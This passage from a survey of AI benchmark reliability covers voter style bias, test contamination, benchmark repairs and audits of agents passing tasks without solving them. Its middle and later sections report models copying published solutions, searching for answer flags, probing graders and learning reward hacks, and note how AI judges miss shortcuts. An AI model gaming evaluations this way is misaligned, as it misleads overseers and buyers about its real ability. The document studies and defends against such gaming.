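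Another version enforces the producer's ranking only between models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate two models, their order depends only on the votes, so a mistaken or dishonest ranking has no lasting effect. Producers who don't know which of their models is better could also find out through private testing. Hays and colleagues consider this testing harmless to the ranking as long as the platform discards the test votes and collects new ones after release. Discarding the votes would remove the advantage of lucky test scores, but producers would still benefit from seeing more of the visitors' questions.

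None of these versions solves the problem of clones that arrive one after another. A producer could enter a copy, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy gets lucky and the producer regains the old advantage. The platform could require producers to rank new models below their old ones, but a company's new model is often better than its last, so the rule would penalize real improvements. Models arrive on Arena one after another, so the platform would need to solve this problem before relying on You-Rank-We-Rank.

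### What voters reward

Removing luck makes a ranking a more accurate record of what voters prefer, but voters may prefer an answer for its presentation rather than its substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate the two in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, the research group that started the arena.

They added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. They did the same for headings, bold text and lists. The calculation then estimates how much each feature affects the vote and how strong each model would be if the two answers had the same style.

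Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the analysis, using a Gemini model to classify tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Once the calculation allowed for style and tone, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient more than five times as large as any other.

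This is good evidence that style and votes are correlated, but only indirect evidence that voters choose style over accuracy, because neither analysis checked whether the answers were correct. A longer answer may also win because it explains more, in which case the adjustment penalises useful explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials. The most direct test would be to show some voters an answer in a plain format and others the same content in a decorated format.

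In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the adjustment lowers the yield of padding as a way for developers to game the score. It covers only the features that Arena measures, though, and the right correction may vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to unadjusted scores because style affected votes differently there.

In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena began to rank models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by voter preference. The same month, it introduced automatic rankings produced by models trained on millions of past votes. These rankings are likely to reproduce the voters' taste for style unless Arena corrects for it.

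Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, scores models on what happens during real work sessions, such as whether a user has to correct them. By November it covered 10.9 million sessions, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. The scoring rule was hard to get right even though the leaderboard measured behaviour directly. At first, the score for responding to users counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September, Arena changed the rule to count every turn it could judge.

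## Score records: how much gaming shows up across many models

Arena's visitors keep supplying new questions, but most benchmarks reuse the same ones for years. Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's training data, so they look for gaming in the scores. One method is to write a new test that matches an old one and see how much models' scores drop. Another is to compare models' scores on benchmarks that developers target with their scores on benchmarks that developers ignore. Either way, a gap in scores is good evidence of gaming only if the two sets of questions are equally hard.

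### New copies of old tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues retested ImageNet models on new photographs. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed almost the same. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had been overfitting to the old photographs.

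The size of the drop also depended on which photographs the researchers kept. Another version included only photographs that at least 70% of human checkers had matched to the label. On that version, the eleven best models each lost less than one point on a score that allows five guesses, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. Recht and colleagues concluded that the photographs in the first version were slightly harder and that overfitting had not caused the drop.

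Kaggle contests have a public leaderboard that contestants can see throughout and a private one, based on different test data, that stays hidden until the end (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than a hundred contests and found that they were usually close, with little sign of substantial overfitting. This result is reassuring about repeated submissions, but it provides little evidence about contamination because Kaggle contestants could not see the test answers.

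Contamination was the main worry by 2024, when *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new word problems matched to GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (13 in the paper's first version), while the leading models lost little. Such uneven drops can change a ranking. A model that loses 8 points falls behind a rival that scored 5 points lower on the old test and loses nothing.

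### Fresh mathematics and disguised code

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics contests soon after the contests took place. It compared scores on the 2025 AIME, a contest for American school students, with scores on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year. It used human results to allow for a change in difficulty. A model that matched the top 10% of contestants in one year, for example, should match the top 10% in the other.

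Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest.

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and every model is tested on the same ones. If the 2025 problems happened to suit people better than machines, every model's 2024 score would look inflated. That would not explain why QwQ-Preview-32B stood out so much from the rest. Even a new contest can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 2025 problems, mostly the easier ones.

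In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code did. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fault. For example, a function group called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks |
|---|---|---|
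| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

DeepSeek's model stayed far ahead, but the two OpenAI models narrowly swapped places. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points on 300 tasks that the researchers picked because models showed the clearest signs of having memorized them. Renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points alone for the three models in the table.

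Strange names might make any project harder to work on, so the researchers also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues posted after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. That sample is small. If the disguise had cut successes by about a quarter, as it did on the old tasks, the model would have solved only four or five fewer issues, and chance could hide a difference of that size. The number of actions the model took is more persuasive evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on the old tasks and by only 8% on the new ones.

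*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) includes a similar comparison using MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% but stayed ahead. Some of the drop may be unrelated to gaming, because the altered tasks could be harder.

### Whether contamination changes the order

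Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested rankings directly using existing results from 47 models on 3,691 items from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. Each item appeared in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that remembers the published wording should do better on the original, while one that has the skill should do about equally well on both.

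The models ranked in almost the same order on the original items as on paraphrases, with a rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical order. No model moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark had unusually higher scores on the original items than on both paraphrases and newly written items. The largest gap over paraphrases was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

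The method can detect severe contamination. Xiao and Cheng tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. With the standard version of that training, models scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases. One of the contaminated models fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when they switched to paraphrases. But the method missed models trained on paraphrased test items, which Xiao and Cheng detected only by using newly written items.

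The 47 models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 and vary greatly in size, so large differences in ability keep much of the ranking stable. The order of closely matched models could change more easily. The audit also compares each model with its peers, so it can't detect contamination that they all share. The first half of the paper's title, that contamination inflates scores, therefore rests mainly on earlier research.

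Contamination can vary widely among newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models by giving each a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test items word for word, with answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

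The researchers then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this rescoring assumes that it couldn't have solved any of the memorised items without memorising them. On GSM8K, the rescoring cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, even though the published figures imply that it got about 86% of the remaining items right. It may have memorised some of those too. The experiment is very strong evidence that ERNIE's training data contained test items, but much weaker evidence that ERNIE is the worst of the four models.

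### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Paraphrases and replicas test one benchmark at a time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most of them worked at the research group Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind funded the project. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

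Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model whose capability is half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%.

The researchers find the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. They can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of the Winogrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

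Ho and colleagues used the scale to look for gaming as follows:

1. They labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it.
2. To compare tests of similar difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, and they chose ten others.
3. They estimated every model's capability once from each group. Both estimates included one shared benchmark to fix the scale, and the researchers repeated the exercise with different shared benchmarks.
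4. They compared the average gap between the two estimates with the gaps they got by splitting the benchmarks at random.

Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, that would raise a score from 50% to 56%. But on average, 22% of random splits produced a gap at least that large, and the share ranged from 10% to 37% depending on the shared benchmark. Ho and colleagues therefore found no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting.

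### What the null result excludes

With only 19 benchmarks, the test could reliably detect only a large effect. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, the published figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units. The true gap would then have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of frontier progress, for the test to detect it four times out of five. The test would more likely than not have missed a boost worth four months.

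The way Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks probably weakened the test further. They counted a benchmark as optimized-for for all developers if even one had published a score on it, and publishing a score doesn't prove that a developer trained for the benchmark. Training can also raise scores on similar benchmarks in the other group. For example, SWE-bench Verified counts as optimized-for and GSO does not, but training a model to repair software may well help it make software faster.

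The researchers also left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many agent set-ups built for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for estimating general capability, since such systems would distort the scale, but it also removes some of the most obvious places to look for gaming.

Gaming common to all developers is the hardest kind for this method to find. Suppose preparation for one benchmark is worth g units of capability to every model. The expected score is then

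σ(α(C + g − D)) = σ(α(C − (D − g))).

The right-hand side describes unprepared models taking a benchmark that is g units easier. The calculation can't distinguish these two situations, so it lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leaves the models' estimated capabilities almost unchanged. The test can therefore detect gaming mainly when some models benefit from it more than others.

Developers share some ways of getting higher scores. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text for training language models, and found that 27.7% of MMLU entries and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge entries were contaminated. Any developer that trains on similar web pages may pick up the same test items. The fine-tuning experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggested that newer models as a group had an advantage from test preparation.

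*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that benchmark-specific behaviour was common among the highest-scoring speech recognition models on two public tests. These models tended to reproduce the benchmark's transcript even when the audio contradicted it.

### Public and private benchmarks

Sorting benchmarks by whether their questions are public gives a different result from Ho and colleagues' split. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measures how long open-weight models took to reach each score level after the first closed model did, on nine public and eight private benchmarks. The delay was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

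This suggests that developers of open-weight models gained more from being able to see the questions. But the private group included all the benchmarks classed as reasoning tests, so the two groups also measured different abilities. Evaluators often ran open-weight models through outside services to keep private questions secret, and those services may have made the models perform slightly worse. Some developers of closed models also had access to supposedly private questions, which would make the delay look longer than it was.

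Forecasts of when a capability will become freely available depend on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI, whose combined index uses Ho and colleagues' method, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The private benchmarks suggest the lag could be about twice as long.

### Inflated scores in the right order

Suppose 27.7% of a benchmark's items have leaked, as in the MMLU example, and every model has memorised all the leaked answers. This is an extreme case, since a model doesn't remember everything in its training data. If a model would otherwise get a share t of the items right, its score becomes

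0.277 + 0.723t.

A higher t always gives a higher score, so the ranking stays correct. But the ranking can change if only some models have memorised the answers.

| Model | Score without memorisation | All three memorise | Only B and C memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71.1% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| C | 40% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. If all three models have memorised the answers, a buyer who wants the best one will still correctly choose A. But the buyer will expect A to fail about 29 of every 100 similar new tasks, when it will actually fail 40, which may be too many to justify using AI at all. Memorisation also shrinks A's lead over C from 20 points to 14.5, so a buyer might choose C because it is cheaper and seems nearly as good.

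Score inflation also distorts forecasts if it grows over time. Suppose the best model's true success rate rises from 50% to 54% to 58% over two years, while the share of answers it has memorised rises from zero to 10% to 20%. Its published scores will be 50%, 58.6% and 66.4%, so progress will look about twice as fast as it is. Extending that trend for two more years gives a predicted score of about 83%, while extending the trend in the true success rate gives 66%.

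## Audits of agent tests: passing a task without solving it

Besides relying on memorised answers, an agent can use its tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to find answers during the test. Unlike a model taking a multiple-choice exam, which can only pick an answer, an agent repairing a program can read files, search the web, run code and sometimes alter the computer that will grade its work. If one of these actions is an easier way to pass than repairing the program, the agent may take it, even if its developer never thought of that shortcut.

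Shao, Chen and colleagues conclude in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) that "every available action that can improve the score belongs to the effective task". Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, similarly define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the designer implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that anyone would object. CAISI's *Background* page adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep to the task's intent.

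### Flaws in 15 benchmarks

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 run records, which log everything an agent did and how it was scored. The records came from 15 benchmarks in areas such as web research, software repair and machine learning. One benchmark had two versions, making 16 sets of runs. An AI judge looked for evidence that a flaw in the set-up had affected the score. The flaws fell into five classes. The table shows how many sets of runs contained each class and how much scores differed with and without the flaw, on a scale from 0 to 1.

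| Class of flaw | Sets of runs affected | Measured score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can find a published answer | 8 | 0.45 |
| The agent can reach files meant to stay hidden | 8 | None measured |
| The agent can predict how the test generates its problems | 5 | 0.62 |
| Feedback during the task reveals the answer | 0 | 0.84 |
| The grader gives credit for invalid work | 6 | 0.86 and 1.00 |

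The judge found 431 affected runs. Of these, 331 came from Frontier Science, where agents often found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. All 494 Frontier Science runs in the audit were passes, so about two thirds of those passes were misleading. Five sets had no affected runs. Another five contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so the audit can't be used to estimate an average rate for agent benchmarks.

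The score gaps also come from selected cases, so they show how badly a flaw can distort a score but not how much scores are usually inflated. The gap of 1.00 comes from an empty submission that received full marks until the researchers checked whether it was valid. Two others, including the one for feedback, come from the team behind EdgeBench, a separate benchmark. The gap of 0.45 compares runs that closely matched the source paper with runs that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

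### Cheating on cybersecurity tasks

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode, 2026) measured how often models take shortcuts when nobody tells them not to. The researchers gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark based on hacking competitions. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string, called a flag, by breaking a cipher or exploiting a weakness in a program. The agents could search the web, where people had published solutions.

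Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 runs. An AI judge read the record of each run, and a program scanned it for suspicious patterns. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The researchers then excluded 23 runs in which one model had mostly stopped without trying.

| Instruction | Runs with a cheating attempt | Pass rate | Legitimate solve rate | Share of passes involving cheating |
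|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Told to solve the task legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Warned that cheating means automatic failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

A legitimate solve is a pass in which the model did the intended work without a shortcut. Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no tasks.

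The plain instruction barely changed the total number of passes among the 21 models with valid runs in both conditions, which went from 205 to 204. But passes involving cheating fell from 75 to 30, while legitimate solves rose from 130 to 174. Many models could evidently solve tasks on which they had cheated, so the 26.1% understates what they could do honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a pass as cheated if the model searched for a solution, even if it found none, so models may have solved some of those tasks themselves after a failed search.

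Even with the strict warning, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Cases of searching the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but cases of probing the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Each model tried each task only once per instruction, and the researchers estimate that a difference of up to four tasks between two of a model's results could be due to chance.

### Why earlier audits found less

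In CAISI's logs, Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs. The rates for two kinds of cheating on SWE-bench Verified were 0.1% and 0.2%, and an internal version of the security benchmark CVE-Bench had the highest rate, 4.8%.

Those percentages are shares of all runs, whereas Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. Dreadnode's comparable figure is 78 cheated passes in 506 runs, or about 15%, which is still some 50 times CAISI's rate on Cybench. Another earlier audit, cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, counted only successful Cybench runs and found cheating in 3.4% of them.

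Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have lowered the earlier rates. That probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says its prompts did not forbid looking up Cybench solutions. But Dreadnode's agents used different models and had dedicated web-search tools. Its reviewers also flagged searches by their wording, while earlier auditors looked for confirmed successes, so none of these rates is a fixed property of Cybench.

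Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that every model it examined attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. AISI attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them, so developers can probably reduce cheating.

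### Paying for passes or for legitimate solves

Two of the models Dreadnode tested rank differently depending on whether the leaderboard counts all passes or only legitimate solves. With no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 14, but Opus had only 8 legitimate solves and Sonnet had 10. When the researchers told both models to work legitimately, Opus had 20 legitimate solves and Sonnet had 9. Sonnet's earlier two-task lead could be chance, and it disappeared once Opus did the intended work. A designer who wants to compare capability should therefore prevent shortcuts or clearly forbid them before the test, as well as subtract the passes that used them afterwards.

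Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks legitimately and passes another 20 through shortcuts, while model B solves 60 legitimately and passes 2 through shortcuts. A scores higher, 70 to 62, even though B solves 10 more tasks legitimately. If A's developer trained it to stop taking shortcuts, and it then solved 5 of those 20 tasks legitimately, its score would fall from 70 to 55.

| Leaderboard counts | A now | A after the training | B |
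|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 70 | 55 | 62 |
| Legitimate solves | 50 | 55 | 60 |

If A's developer corrected the behaviour, A would lose 15 points and first place on a leaderboard that counts passes, but gain 5 points on one that counts legitimate solves.

A model can learn shortcuts that its developer did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it passes, so a practice task that leaks its answer rewards the model for looking for the leak. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a developer's report on training a model, describes 60 training environments that revealed some form of the reference answer, and how the developer repaired them. Even after one set of programming tasks had been cleaned, agents fetched the project or its fix from the web in 24 of 66 audited sessions.

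In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard programming tasks in a sealed environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model searched for an answer anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui blames training environments that leak answers. The Avalon-M1 findings make this plausible, but Gui did not test it by training models with and without leaks. Some of the actions he counts as searching, such as checking what software is installed, can also be ordinary troubleshooting.

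One recent model's result depended mostly on how cheating was scored. METR (2026), which tests leading models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model scored below Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure.

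### Repairing the test

Removing the usable shortcuts from a test avoids having to decide how to score solutions that use them, but SWE-Bench Pro shows how much work that takes. It was designed to succeed SWE-bench Verified, before Verified was retired as a frontier measure. Its tasks come from real software projects, and the public version accidentally included later project history that contained the fixes.

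*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58% and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points, but barely changed the scores of several other models. Models could also find answers on the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

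While rebuilding the benchmark for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks it passed. When they blocked the source of those solutions, the model still passed 237 of the tasks. As in Dreadnode's experiment, the model could often do the work it had skipped, so treating every copied pass as a failure would have underestimated its ability.

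Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. When one engineer revised an instruction, another who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The researchers blocked all network access except the connection to the model while the agent worked. They graded each submission in a fresh copy of the environment, so changes the agent had made elsewhere could not affect the grade.

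About 400 of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks had defects that could make a correct solution fail, such as a test for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. Repairs therefore allow more correct solutions to pass, as well as removing undeserved passes. The best system now completes 99.4% of the tasks, which leaves little room to compare the top systems. The new protocol can't stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data, and a person or program still has to check the submission for fake components.

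Software can help search for flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that attacks a benchmark before any model is tested on it. The tool found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, alternating attacks and repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. These percentages count only attacks the tool could find, and a stronger agent may find others.

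Cutting off internet access can also make a test less realistic, because programmers and security researchers use the web at work. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents on security tests install software and visit approved sites.

### Run records and automated judges

If some shortcuts remain possible, people running a leaderboard that counts legitimate solves have to inspect how each pass came about. Published run records let outsiders do this too. CAISI notes that SWE-bench's public records let users go back and assess how leaked project history had affected its leaderboard. Asking the models can't replace this inspection, because those AISI tested described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

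Records of agent runs are often too long for people to read in full, so evaluators use AI judges, whose accuracy varies widely. Shao and colleagues' judge could consult the task's rules, the submission and the grader's output. On 50 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest ones. In *BenchShield* (2026), a judge that saw only the task, the agent's actions and the reported result missed 65% of the shortcuts and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. The two studies used different runs and judges, but CAISI also found that its judges became more reliable when they knew the intended solution.

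Applying these error rates to models A and B shows how much the judge matters.

| Model | Passes | True legitimate solves | Passes accepted by Shao and colleagues' judge | Passes accepted by BenchShield's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 46.4 | 31.8 |
| B | 62 | 60 | 50.5 | 23.8 |

The better judge correctly ranks B first. The worse judge puts A back in the lead because it accepts most shortcuts and rejects most legitimate work.

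Even the better judge misses about 24% of shortcuts, so on a task the model can't solve, a shortcut earns 0.24 points on average, compared with zero for an honest failure. Deducting 0.31 points for each detected shortcut would cancel that advantage. But it would also penalize honest solutions that the judge wrongly flagged, so developers would need a way to appeal.

Identifying the exact step where a model cheated is harder than flagging a whole run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted artificial shortcuts into 169 real run records. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 69% of the offending steps, but only about 55% of its flags were correct. Judges are also less accurate when they can't see the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, 2026), the probability that a judge rated a random shortcut run as more suspicious than a random honest one fell from 0.97 to 0.92 without the reasoning.

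Cheaper detectors may work as well as AI judges. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a simple classifier that works on a numerical summary of each record and costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of shortcuts, compared with 71% for the judge. If 100 of 1,000 passes were shortcuts, it would catch 83 of them and wrongly flag 45 legitimate passes. More than a third of its flags would be false, so someone should review them before changing a score.

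### Terminal-Bench's clean-up

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has faced misconduct by both models and the people who submit them. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes an apparently top-ranked entry from OpenBlock Labs that had changed the time limits, which the organisers accepted as an honest mistake. They later removed the same agent from the leaderboard because its program contained encrypted solutions, and the company apologised. They also removed an agent from QuantFlow that included the test files, which QuantFlow called an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, had sometimes downloaded solutions from the web, and the organisers changed the scores for those runs to zero.

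After these cases, Terminal-Bench announced rules that require a run record for every pass, and an AI judge checks every record. If the model took a shortcut, that run scores zero. If the submitter altered the test or supplied answers, the organisers remove the whole entry. Submitters can contest a judgement, and the organisers promised to publish the judge so that developers could check their runs before submitting them. Publishing the judge makes the process fairer, but a developer could also use it to adjust an agent until its shortcuts were no longer detected.

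The organisers then built more of the protection into the test itself. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, they ran agents that deliberately tried to cheat on each proposed task, and they separated the computer the agent uses from the one that grades its work. They kept web access and told agents not to look for solutions, an instruction they describe as "surprisingly effective". In Terminal-Bench 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because solutions had become public. Users can now see from the version number whether a change requires new runs or only regrading. If the organisers close a loophole in the grader, they can regrade saved work and correct old scores without rerunning every agent.

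## Case records: SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

Terminal-Bench's organisers repaired their test while developers were still competing on it. Three better-known benchmarks have longer public histories, which help with different design questions: how a benchmark ages (SWE-bench Verified), who controls the test (FrontierMath), and how developers respond to hidden tests (ARC-AGI).

These three benchmarks are famous, and their designers published unusually full accounts of what went wrong, so they are not a random sample of the hundreds in use. A benchmark whose sponsor stayed secret, for example, could not be among them. The cases can therefore prove that a problem occurs and help explain how, but they can't be used to estimate how often. OpenAI was also involved in all three, so we can learn little from them about other developers.

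### How SWE-bench Verified aged

The original SWE-bench (2023) took its tasks from bug reports and feature requests that programmers on 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. Some of the hidden tests that grade a model's code rejected correct changes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

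Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models kept failing. It selected 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail that the request never mentioned. One task, for example, failed every solution that lacked a function named "get_annotation". Other tests checked behaviour beyond what the request described. In one task, the tests covered a fix for three bug reports, but the model saw only one of the reports.

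Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The tests had not changed since 2024, but the faults could explain a larger share of failures as scores rose. A model that passes 40% of the tasks fails 300, and the faults can explain at most 82 of those. A model that passes 80.9% fails about 96, and the faults could explain most of them.

A model that remembers the original fix can pass a task that is almost impossible otherwise. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which made up 6.2 percentage points of its score. While working on one of them, it recalled when the project had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the request didn't mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the request for some tasks.

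OpenAI published examples of models remembering tasks but did not publish how many tasks each model remembered. The evidence establishes that about a sixth of the tasks were faulty and that models from three companies had seen some of the answers. OpenAI also inferred that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful progress in real software development, which is probably too strong. When Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the same projects, scores fell by 6 to 11 points, but the best of the three models they tested stayed far ahead.

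There is also no evidence that any developer trained on the tasks deliberately. The projects are public and popular, so developers could easily have collected the fixes by accident. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which benchmark buyers look at, which could have influenced its decision to drop this one. However, OpenAI says it first noticed the contamination in its own models.

### What replaced it

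OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249.

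Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement, or because the tests are too weak to detect an incomplete fix.

Dan and colleagues have since rebuilt SWE-Bench Pro, but the best system already completes 99.4% of the new version. Neither successor could separate the strongest models for long.

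*The Benchmark Ceiling* offers a formula for this kind of ageing. An item's power to tell leading models apart is

φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

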